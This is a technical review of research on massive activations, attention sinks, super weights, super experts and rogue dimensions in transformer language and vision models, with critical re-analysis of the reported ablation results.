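Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested seven models by placing every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Whether a token develops massive activations therefore depends much more on its position than on its meaning.

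Their explanation starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is therefore exactly 1 in every head, and its attention output is

Attention(h) = W h̃

where h̃ is the token's normalized vector and W is a fixed matrix that combines the value and output weights of all the heads. Nothing from the rest of the text enters the formula. A later token divides its attention among several tokens, so its output is a mixture that changes with the context. During training, the model can therefore learn a W that pushes first tokens, and few others, in the direction that triggers the feed-forward block.

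This explanation is incomplete because a fixed matrix sends different vectors to different places. For W to move nearly all the vectors the same way, they must have something in common. The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their starting vectors have hardly moved from their random initial values. Training may therefore give all common tokens a shared component, which these characters would lack.

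Periods and newlines can reach the same state at later positions. In the early layers, their vectors line up with the normalization's learned scale, so they are unusually large after normalization. Many heads then put most of the token's attention on the token itself, much as a first token can attend only to itself. This would apply to every period, however, so it does not explain why only the first period or newline spikes in LLaMA2-7B.

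The first token in a text does not always have massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) describes first tokens in Mistral-7B that have neither massive activations nor a sink. If the start-of-text marker is placed before them, the marker has massive activations and the first delimiter loses the ones it had. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a start-of-text marker still have sinks at the first position, so at least one mechanism must produce sinks without the marker's learned vector.

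GPT-2 can recognize the first position more directly, because it adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) approximates the positional signal after the first layer as the position vector plus the feed-forward block's response to it. At the first position, this approximation has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the real contribution. In most deep layers, many heads have a constant term in their queries that matches this signal, so they favour the first token regardless of the text. GPT-2's sinks may therefore depend less on the few largest values, which would fit the test by Owen and colleagues, where removing those values had little effect on the model.

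### From a spike to an attention sink

Very different spike tokens become nearly the same vector in the normalized input to attention blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the four values form two pairs, 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477, which presumably belong to the two spike tokens. The first pair is more than three times the size of the second, but the ratio within each pair is nearly the same (1.69 and 1.68). Shangwen Sun and colleagues list such fixed ratios among the regular properties of massive activations.

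The vector with the larger pair has a length of about 3,044, and the other a length of about 933. With 4,096 channels, √d is 64, so the sizes in the normalized copies, before the learned scale, are

- 2,622 × 64 / 3,044 ≈ 55 and 1,547 × 64 / 3,044 ≈ 33 for one token
- 802 × 64 / 933 ≈ 55 and 477 × 64 / 933 ≈ 33 for the other

A value of 0.2 in any other channel becomes about 0.004 in the first copy and 0.014 in the second. A word like "Summer" and a period now have the same two large entries and almost nothing else, so there is little left to distinguish them. This matches measurements in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of spike tokens differ before block 4 but have cosine similarities close to 1 afterwards.

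Each head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized vector by a matrix. Because only two entries of a spike token's vector matter, the result is close to a fixed combination of two rows of the matrix, so a head gives every spike token about the same key in every text. (This ignores Llama's rotation of keys and queries according to position.) This consistency makes the key easy for queries to match. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and these heads develop sinks. In other heads, the queries are not consistently closer to the spike key, and attention depends on the content of the text.

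The difference in scores need not be large. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the average scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B tend to be negative, while those for spike tokens are slightly positive. If 99 ordinary tokens score −4 and one spike token scores 1, softmax gives the spike token e¹ / (e¹ + 99e⁻⁴), or about 60% of the attention, compared with 1% under an even split.

The spike token's value vector is nearly constant for the same reason its key is, so a head that attends to it adds almost the same vector to every token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues separated this contribution from the rest of the attention output and found it nearly identical across tokens and very similar across texts. Massive activations therefore act as biases in a second sense. Besides being constant themselves, they supply a constant to the other tokens through attention.

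Several observations connect spikes to sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the spike tokens (the first token and the period) from layer 3 onwards, one layer after the massive activations appear. Changing the trigger gives more direct evidence. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured that token's share of attention in the next layer. Setting the channel to −7.5 or below eliminated the massive activations and reduced the share from 0.89 to about 0.46. Much of the remaining 0.46 may not be a sink. In a ten-token sentence, evenly spread attention would already give the first token an average share of 0.29, because early tokens have few others to attend to.

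In the same experiment, the share stayed near 0.89 even with channel 894 set to zero, which is a normal value for tokens that don't spike. Only clearly negative values reduced it, so other channels must also help distinguish the first token.

In a finished model, the spike comes before the sink, but the order may be different during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that sinks come first and massive activations develop in response. When many tokens attend to the first one, the training signals from all of them flow back to it, and the paper finds that these signals are most concentrated at the first token in both newly trained and released models. Normalization divides the signal passing back through it by the vector's length, so a very long vector would protect the earlier layers from an excessive signal. On this view, the values become large during training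 because of this protective effect, and the model later comes to rely on them as constants.

Another small training experiment suggests that massive activations have some function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected stream from which they had to read their answer. Massive activations reappeared there, at the first token and in a fixed channel, and pressure to keep the stream sparse made them larger. Other training experiments have produced models with sinks and almost no massive activations, so massive activations can help create a sink, but they are not the only way to get one.

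### Images and other networks

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large versions of two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, again in fixed channels but at patches that varied from image to image. This fits the explanation for text, because every patch can attend to all the others and none is limited to attending to itself. The massive activations also appear later than in language models, at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP. Zeroing the two largest in CLIP cut accuracy sharply, but setting them to their averages hardly changed it. The large version of a third model, MAE, had no massive activations, but its channel 927 was large at every patch, which is closer to an outlier feature. Some versions of DINOv2 have extra tokens called registers, which contain no part of the image. In the largest of these versions,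 the massive activations appear only at the third register, and replacing all the registers with their averages in every layer left accuracy at 87.0%.

Massive activations may not require attention. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in a convolutional network, ResNet18, and in a simple feed-forward network with residual connections, both trained to classify small images. In ResNet18 they grow gradually with depth instead of appearing in one layer. The researchers propose that large values move a network's internal state away from the points where its non-linear units switch on or off, so that small, deliberately harmful changes to the input have less effect. In their training runs, robustness to such changes rose together with the massive activations. Zeroing the largest activations in the small GPT reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, but it also ruined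 ordinary accuracy, and a damaged model may be easier to disturb for many reasons. This explanation does not depend on attention sinks, so it could also apply to networks that have none.

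## Super weights: single parameters that a model cannot lose

The massive activations in a model have to come from its weights, and Yu and colleagues traced one of them to a single parameter. Their main example is Llama-7B, the first of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The parameter is in the down-projection of layer 3, at row 3968 and column 7003. (Layers here count from 1, while Yu and colleagues count from 0.)

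*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* tests a model after setting its super weight to zero. A separate test keeps the super weight and zeroes the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
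| Super weight zeroed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| Super weight zeroed, activation restored by hand | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

The last column averages seven sets of questions. Guessing would average about 30%, so the model without its super weight does little better than chance. Accuracy fell the most, from 73.5% to 0.5%, on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

Enlarging the super weight has much less effect than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3, and the best factor raised Llama-7B's mean accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%. In three other models, the gain was 0.1 percentage points or less. They chose each factor using the same accuracy they reported, so gains this small could come from the choice alone.

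### Finding the weight from two spikes

Call each entry of the feed-forward block's expanded vector a unit, and let X be the input to the down-projection D and Y its output. Where one large weight meets one large input, their product dominates the sum, so for token t, channel k and unit i

Yₜₖ ≈ Xₜᵢ Dₖᵢ

Within the same layer, the position of the output spike gives the weight's row, and the position of the input spike gives its column. In Llama-7B, the largest input to any down-projection is at unit 7003 of layer 3, and the output of that layer spikes in channel 3968.

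Finding a super weight takes one pass through the model on one prompt. Yu and colleagues set each weight they found to zero and searched again, repeating this until the largest activations had shrunk. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B have their super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

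In some models, several super weights write to the same channel. All three super weights of Llama 30B write to channel 5633, and all four of OLMo-7B write to channel 269. In Phi-3-mini, two units each write to the same three channels. Yu and colleagues list a super weight in layer 25 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although they say that super weights always lie in an early layer.

### Why one entry can have so large an effect

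The product explains where the spike comes from, but a large weight meets a large input only at certain tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues worked out why in Llama 2 7B. The value of unit i for a normalized token vector h is

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of the matrices G and U that expand the vector. At spike tokens, SiLU returns its input nearly unchanged, so aᵢ ≈ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h). In the units that feed spike channels, the two rows are also nearly parallel. Writing uᵢ ≈ c gᵢ gives

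aᵢ ≈ c (gᵢ·h)²

The output in channel k is this value times Dₖᵢ. With s as the unit-length vector along gᵢ, the result is

Yₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)², with λₖ = c Dₖᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²

The same form holds when several units contribute. Without SiLU, each output of the block is exactly a quadratic form in h. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that a single eigenvalue, λₖ, with direction s, dominates this quadratic form in the spike channels. They call the block a directional quadratic amplifier.

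Normalization fixes the length of h at √d, apart from the learned scale, which the formula absorbs into the weights. So s·h = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between the token's vector and s, and

Yₖ ≈ λₖ d cos² θ

The last line of the paper's derivation drops the square and gives λ√d cos θ, though the line before it is correct. The square makes the block much more selective, because a tenfold increase in cosine produces a hundredfold increase in output. With 4,096 channels, a token whose cosine with s is 0.05 receives about 10λ, while one with a cosine of 0.5 receives 1,024λ.

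In the real block, SiLU pushes large negative inputs towards zero, so only tokens on the positive side of s can spike. A pure quadratic would respond equally to h and −h.

The directions for different spike channels are almost identical, so their massive activations occur at the same tokens, and the ratio between them is the ratio of the channels' λ values, whatever the token. This is why the two pairs of values in LLaMA2-7B have nearly the same ratio. Phi-3-mini's coordinates are also consistent with this, since a single unit that writes to three channels would make all three spike together.

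*Mind the Spike* (2026) tests the idea in models that process images as well as text. It keeps SiLU and searches numerically for the input direction that produces the largest spike. Tokens that went on to spike had median cosines with this direction ranging from 0.08 to 0.62 across models, while in most models 99% of other tokens were below 0.05. The ratio of 0.62 to 0.05 is about 150 when squared, but the ratio of 0.08 to 0.05 is less than 3, so alignment separates the spike tokens clearly in some models and only weakly in others. Even so, the token that went on to spike was the best-aligned one in at least 75% of the images that produced a spike, except in Molmo2-8B, where it was 44%.

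### The same channels in separate papers

Three papers give locations for Llama 2, and the locations agree once they are converted to the same numbering. Mingjie Sun and colleagues count layers from 1, Yu and colleagues count layers from 0, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues count blocks, with two blocks per layer.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Channels with massive activations | 1415, 2533 | 2100, 4743 |
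| Super weight [channel, unit] | [2533, 7890] | [4743, 7678] |
| Super weight's layer, counted from 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer where massive activations appear, counted from 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Block that writes them, counted from 1 | 4 | 8 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search for super weights starts from a spike in the output of a down-projection, so the row it returns is necessarily a spike channel. The match confirms that the teams were looking at the same spikes. The evidence that the weight causes the spike comes from the deletion experiment, where removing the weight shrank the activation by 75%.

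Mistral-7B's super weight writes to channel 2070, which is also one of the two channels with massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B, a later model from the same company. The two findings come from different models, so the search method cannot explain the match. The channels may match because the developers built Mixtral from Mistral-7B's weights.

Each Llama 2 model also has a spike channel with no listed super weight. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) later found one for channel 1415 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language component is a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. They listed both [2533, 7890] and [1415, 7890], so the same unit writes to both channels, as the quadratic account predicts. They deleted the two weights together, so it is unclear whether deleting the second alone would break the model.

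Mingjie Sun and colleagues point to earlier work on an unusually large entry in the 13B model's normalization scale, at channel 2100. Removing that entry is also catastrophic, so a model can depend on a single parameter outside the down-projections too.

### How much of the damage the activation explains

After the super weight was removed, restoring the massive activation at the layer where it first appears recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must do more than create that activation.

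That figure may be too high. On two of the seven sets, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the repaired model's accuracy equals the intact model's to two decimal places. Either accuracy on those two sets recovered completely or the table repeats the intact model's results by mistake. Recovery on the other five ranges from 17% to 43% and averages about 31%.

Perplexity recovered even less. Deleting the weight raised the average prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 5.4 on WikiText-2, and restoring the activation reversed only 0.5 of that increase, or about a tenth. The proportion is about the same on C4.

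The super weight is in a single row of the down-projection, so deleting it changes only channel 3968 at the output of its block. Restoring that channel at every token would undo the deletion completely. Any damage that remains after restoring one cell must therefore come from the same channel at other tokens. The cause might be a second spike token, such as the first period or newline in Llama 2 7B. Or the weight might contribute a little at many ordinary tokens, in which case part of its effect would be on a whole column, as with an outlier feature. Yu and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

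They had also expected attention sinks to disappear with the super weight, but the sinks persisted. Normalization probably explains this. Suppose a token has 2,000 in one channel and 0.2 in each of the other 4,095. If the large value falls to 500, it is still about 64 after normalization, and the others rise only from 0.006 to 0.026. The token's key would hardly change, so other tokens would still attend to it. By the same reasoning, shrinking a spike in a single channel should do little harm, which again suggests that the damage comes from other tokens. The argument is weaker if the token has a second spike channel, because deleting the weight would then change the ratio between the two spikes.

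**Common words.** Yu and colleagues propose that the super weight also suppresses common words such as "the" and punctuation marks. Across 500 prompts, deleting the weight from Llama-7B roughly doubled the average probability of "the" and multiplied those of the period and the comma by about 5 and 10. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. If they are right, the weight does the opposite of some final-layer channels, which favour common words.

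But almost any serious damage might have this effect. A model that can no longer use the context does best by predicting words that are common in any text, and "the" at 9% looks like such a guess. To show that suppressing common words is a specific function of the super weight, researchers would need to damage the model equally in some other way and find a different change in its predictions.

Quantization results also separate the effect of the massive activation from other sources of error. Yu and colleagues replaced the super activation with the median value, rounded everything to 8 bits and then restored the original value. On WikiText-2, this removed 60% of the perplexity that simple 8-bit rounding had added in Llama-7B, but only 9% in Llama 2 7B. Most of the added perplexity in Llama 2 7B must therefore come from something other than this one value.

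For weights, they kept the super weight at full precision and clipped the other large values before rounding to 4 bits. This let them share one scale across larger blocks of weights with less loss of accuracy. Earlier methods already protected the super weight without singling it out. AWQ, which enlarges important weights before rounding them, multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12.

### A search by size that found nothing

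In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in ten models. They used coordinates they attribute to Yu and colleagues for five of the models, and zeroed the two largest down-projection weights they could find in the other five.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
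| *Published coordinates* | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| *Largest weights* | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
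| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first half of the table is a strong replication. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. This may be because picking the most likely of four given answers is easier than writing text, and because Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of the four weights listed for that model. The directory in Yu and colleagues' paper has no entry for Llama-3-8B, so the source of the three coordinates for that model is unclear.

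They conclude from the second half that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The experiment cannot support so broad a claim, because it shows only that ten particular large weights are dispensable, and these five models could still have super weights elsewhere. A weight's contribution is Xₜᵢ Dₖᵢ, so a large Dₖᵢ contributes little if Xₜᵢ is always near zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not need its largest weights, even though they are larger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83). A search by size would have failed in Llama-7B as well, because some of the 7,000 weights whose removal lowered accuracy by one point were larger than the super weight. They note in the appendix that a search based on activations might find weights that a ranking by size misses.

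Su and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B for matching activation spikes and found four weights in layer 2, all in column 1417, which write to channels 400, 698, 1159 and 2029. Deleting all four made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. Mao and colleagues found that a moderate value in channel 894 triggers the spike in the same layer. Together, the two results suggest that channel 894 excites unit 1417, which then writes to the four spike channels.

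Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested three of these five models with a different method. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen tenfold. A neuron here is one output of a matrix, so zeroing it removes the effect of a whole row of weights. All 21 models they tested collapsed after losing between 3 and 45 neurons, most of them outputs of down-projections. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B each collapsed after losing four, and Qwen2.5-1.5B after losing eleven.

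In the two Llama models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four neurons. The 1B model's perplexity was 17.9 when intact, below 18.5 with any one neuron zeroed, below 25 with any three zeroed, and 1.6 million with all four zeroed. The four neurons may be the same four channels that Su and colleagues found, and the quadratic account offers an explanation for the pattern. As long as one spike channel remains, the token's vector is still very long and its normalized copy has only a few large entries, but removing the last one would turn the spike token into an ordinary token.

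If so, Llama-3.2-1B depends on a group of four neurons but has no single parameter that it cannot lose. This is another reason to doubt the null results, since zeroing two weights might have had little effect even at the right coordinates. Removing any two of the four neurons raised perplexity to less than 20.

Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, and the next most consistent weight did so in 63% of them. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight can produce a large spike in every passage without being known to be critical.

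In the rest of their paper, they test whether fine-tuning only the most important weights is an efficient way to adapt a model, and find that it is not. OLMo-1B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing, after they trained between 100 and 8,192 weights chosen for their large size. Training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. Very few of thousands of large weights can be super weights in the original sense, so the experiment is better evidence about changing large weights in isolation than about super weights.

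### Super experts

Mixture-of-experts models replace a layer's feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. A massive activation might come from one expert or from many together. Su and colleagues recorded the largest output of every expert's down-projection in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts. The top three reached 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth reached only 63.5. They call an expert a super expert if its largest output is above the 99.5th percentile and above a tenth of the model's maximum, and if it is in a layer where massive activations form.

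The three experts are in layers 2, 3 and 4. The router gives each an exceptionally high score for the first token, and each adds to the massive activation, which therefore grows over three layers instead of appearing in one. When Su and colleagues made the model skip all three, the massive activations disappeared. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.70 to 59.86, and mean accuracy on nine sets of questions fell from 70% to 55%. Skipping three random experts left perplexity at 8.71, as did skipping three experts in the last layer that also have extreme outputs but do not contribute to the massive activations. The size of an expert's output is therefore a poor guide to its importance, just as the size of a weight is a poor guide to the importance of that weight.

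Mixtral-8x7B has one super expert, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, has ten. Removing those ten raised DeepSeek-R1's perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its mean score on five difficult science, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell from 76% to 2%. On mathematics problems, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Perplexity measures each prediction given correct preceding text, so it may not reflect a failure that builds up as a model continues from its own output.

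Skipping the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B also reduced attention to the first token by about 90% in most layers, whereas deleting Llama-7B's super weight did not remove the attention sinks. The two results may be compatible, because deleting the super weight left a quarter of the spike, which would still dominate the normalized vector, while skipping the experts removed the spike entirely.

Single weights again cause the damage in the Qwen3 experts. Su and colleagues found one such weight in each of the three experts, and all three weights write to channel 940. For the Ceramic company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) zeroed one weight in each of the same experts, and the model's answers became strings of repeated symbols. Attention to the first token fell here too. But the model still did better than guessing on a sample of 570 multiple-choice questions.

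Wesel also found candidate super weights in three other mixture-of-experts models, but deleting them did no serious harm. Some of the spikes used to identify those candidates appeared only with one prompt. After the deletions, spikes remained at the input or the output of the down-projection but never at both, so several weights may produce them together, or they may start elsewhere. Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is an exception because its training balances the load on experts over a very large batch of text, which lets each expert specialize more. Testing this would require training large models with and without balancing over such large batches.

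The two studies of Qwen3 found different behaviour in the damaged model. Su and colleagues saw it generate text without stopping. They also decomposed the feed-forward outputs of Llama-3.2-1B into simpler features and found that those most closely tied to its super weights respond to the end-of-text marker, so they propose that super experts help a model end its text. But Wesel found that, at ordinary sampling settings, the damaged model often ended its message at once, because the probability of the end marker had risen by 16%. Common words became more likely in Llama-7B, and the end marker became more likely in one Qwen3 experiment but not the other. The tokens that a damaged model favours therefore seem to depend on the model and the prompt, and they are weak evidence of the missing weight's function.

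## Rogue dimensions: channels that dominate cosine similarity

Researchers discovered outlier features because they interfered with compression, and rogue dimensions because they distorted cosine similarity, which is often used to measure how alike two words' vectors are inside a model. Ethayarajh (2019) had found that almost any two words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine similarity close to 1. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model barely distinguishes unrelated words. Timkey and van Schijndel traced the high scores to a handful of channels.

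### One term per channel

Timkey and van Schijndel split cosine similarity into one term per channel, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The averages add up to the layer's anisotropy, so each channel's share is its average divided by that total. They did this in every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained for longer) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in shuffled order). Each model has 12 layers and 768 channels, so an even spread would give each channel about 0.13% of the total.

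In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine similarity is 0.981, and one channel accounts for 99.6% of it. In GPT-2's last layer, three channels account for 97%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the average is only 0.130, and the top channel accounts for 3% of it.

The paper gives enough figures for XLNet's last layer to check the result by hand. Channel 667 averages 180 there, while the other 767 channels average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If channel 667 were exactly 180 at every token, the squared length of a typical vector would be

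180² + 767 × (0.77² + 0.084²) ≈ 32,400 + 460 = 32,860

Channel 667 would then contribute 32,400 / 32,860, or 0.986, to the similarity of any two tokens, and the other channels could add at most 0.014 even if they matched perfectly. The measured average similarity is 0.884. Channel 667 contributes 97.3% of that, or 0.860, and the other channels contribute 0.024. This is more than the 0.014 possible if channel 667 were always 180, so it is probably far below 180 at some tokens.

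### A large constant and a large spread

A channel with nearly the same large value at every token pushes all cosine similarities towards 1 but hardly changes how pairs of tokens rank. With the rounded XLNet figures, two tokens whose other channels have nothing in common would score 0.986, and two whose other channels are identical would score 1. This would leave a range of 0.014 for every difference between words.

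A channel that varies widely can instead determine the similarity of each pair while adding nothing to the average. If it were 180 at half of the tokens and −180 at the other half, its positive and negative products would cancel in the average. But every pair of tokens would have a cosine similarity close to 0.99 or −0.99, depending only on whether the two signs matched.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured this second effect by computing the similarity of every pair with and without the top channels. The squared correlation between the two sets of scores, r², is the share of the variance in the original scores that the remaining channels can explain.

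| Model | Layer | Average similarity | Share of top channel | Share of top three | r² without top channel | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 11 | 0.696 | 66.6% | 94.9% | 0.591 | 0.319 |
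| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In XLNet's last layer, 767 of the 768 channels together explain less than 3% of the variation in similarity. In GPT-2's layer 11, removing one channel changes little, but after removing three, the remaining channels explain only 35% of the variation. The paper's results for removing five channels may be a mistake, because they are identical to the results for removing three in every layer of every transformer, though not in Word2Vec or GloVe.

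In GPT-2's layer 8, the top three channels supply 67% of the average cosine similarity, yet scores computed without them still correlate with the full scores at an r² of 0.797. In that layer, the channels mostly add about the same amount to every pair's score.

However, a large average also magnifies a channel's own variation. If a channel has mean m and two tokens deviate from it by a and b, their product is

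(m + a)(m + b) = m² + m(a + b) + ab

If a channel has a mean of 10, a deviation of 1 changes the product by about 10, so the channel can determine which pairs look similar even if it varies no more than its neighbours. This seems to happen in BERT's layer 3, where removing the top channel leaves an r² of 0.514 between the original and new cosine similarities. For Euclidean distance, where the mean cancels, removing the channel with the highest variance leaves an r² of 0.994.

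Standardization corrects both effects by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it on 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human similarity ratings, using vectors averaged over 200 to 500 sentences per word. Cosine similarity agreed better with the human ratings in nearly every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had looked poor at representing meaning, now did about as well as the middle ones or better. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue channels have exceptionally high variance.

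### Dispensable in the last layer, essential throughout

A channel's share of cosine similarity can differ greatly from its effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one channel at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the channels that dominate similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and rogue channels often mattered more than ordinary ones, though much less than expected from their share of the similarity.

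A large channel in the last layer can still be unimportant, because its effect depends on the weights that turn it into word scores. If those weights are near zero, or nearly equal for every word, the channel has little effect on the softmax output. Some last-layer channels are useful, however, and Macocco and colleagues link the ones they studied to predicting common words.

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports that zeroing a few outlier channels in every layer severely damages several models. In RoBERTa, zeroing two such channels raised the average loss on hidden words from 1.99 to 7.85 (a perplexity of about 7 rising to about 2,600), while zeroing two random channels raised it only to 2.00. When the outlier channels were zeroed only in BERT's last layer, the model still worked. The two papers therefore agree that last-layer outliers are largely dispensable,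 and only the test across all layers shows how much the model depends on these channels in earlier layers.

They found a similar effect in other types of model. Silencing two channels throughout XLNet raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4. In a GPT-2 with 770 million parameters, silencing one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but silencing six multiplied perplexity by more than 300. They chose these channels by how much damage silencing them caused rather than by their share of cosine similarity, so the XLNet and GPT-2 channels may not be the rogue ones.

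### Normalization weights or position vectors

Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the outliers to LayerNorm, the last step of every layer in BERT-type models. LayerNorm multiplies each channel by a learned scale γ, then adds a learned bias β. They looked for channels where both γ and β were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In the 12-layer BERT-base, channels 308 and 381 met this criterion. When they trained a smaller BERT, its outlier weights began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, at about the time the loss began to fall.

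"Outlier" here means unusually large or small. The scale of channel 308, for example, is less than half the average in the first three layers and about twice the average in layers 9 to 11. Outlier channels seem to affect the loss partly because they are unusual in layer after layer, not only because some of their weights are large. Zeroing the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, wherever they were, together with their scales, raised the loss from 2.30 to 3.42, while zeroing the same number of parameters in channels 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53.

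The experiment shows that the model needs the channel, but it is weaker evidence about why the channel's values are large. Setting both γ and β to zero makes the channel's output zero whatever its input, so the experiment doesn't show that LayerNorm made the values large.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the source of the outlier channels in the model's input instead. BERT and RoBERTa add learned position vectors to their input, as GPT-2 does. Luo and colleagues found that channel 557 has the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT's token vectors and is also an outlier in the position vector for the first position. In RoBERTa, the highest value is always in channel 588 and the lowest is usually in channel 77. Both channels are also outliers in RoBERTa's position vectors.

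Kovaleva and colleagues also list RoBERTa's channels 77 and 588, so the two teams were studying the same outliers in that model. The teams' BERT channels do not match, perhaps because they used different releases. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that copies of BERT-base from two repositories have their outliers in different places.

These outliers are almost certainly rogue dimensions. When Luo and colleagues set them to zero in the finished vectors, the average similarity of random words fell close to zero. The number of outliers also matches the number of channels that dominate similarity, which is one in BERT and two in RoBERTa. Removing them made the vectors slightly better on tests of meaning, such as judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, where BERT's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4%.

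Luo and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that position is the source of the extreme channel, and each has a gap. First, only the first position's vector in BERT has the outlier, but the channel is extreme at nearly every token. They suggest that LayerNorm spreads the outlier because all tokens share the same γ and β, so their explanation depends on the normalization weights as well as position.

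Next, they trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, and found that the outlier channels contributed most. But they measured a channel's contribution as its value times its weight, which favours channels with large values. The classifier also had no bias term, so a large, nearly constant channel could have acted as a bias towards the positions that occur most often.

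Finally, they trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. But the other model could not use word order and ended with a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the model with position vectors. In Kovaleva and colleagues' training run, outliers emerged as the model learned, so the model without position vectors might lack them just because it learned so little.

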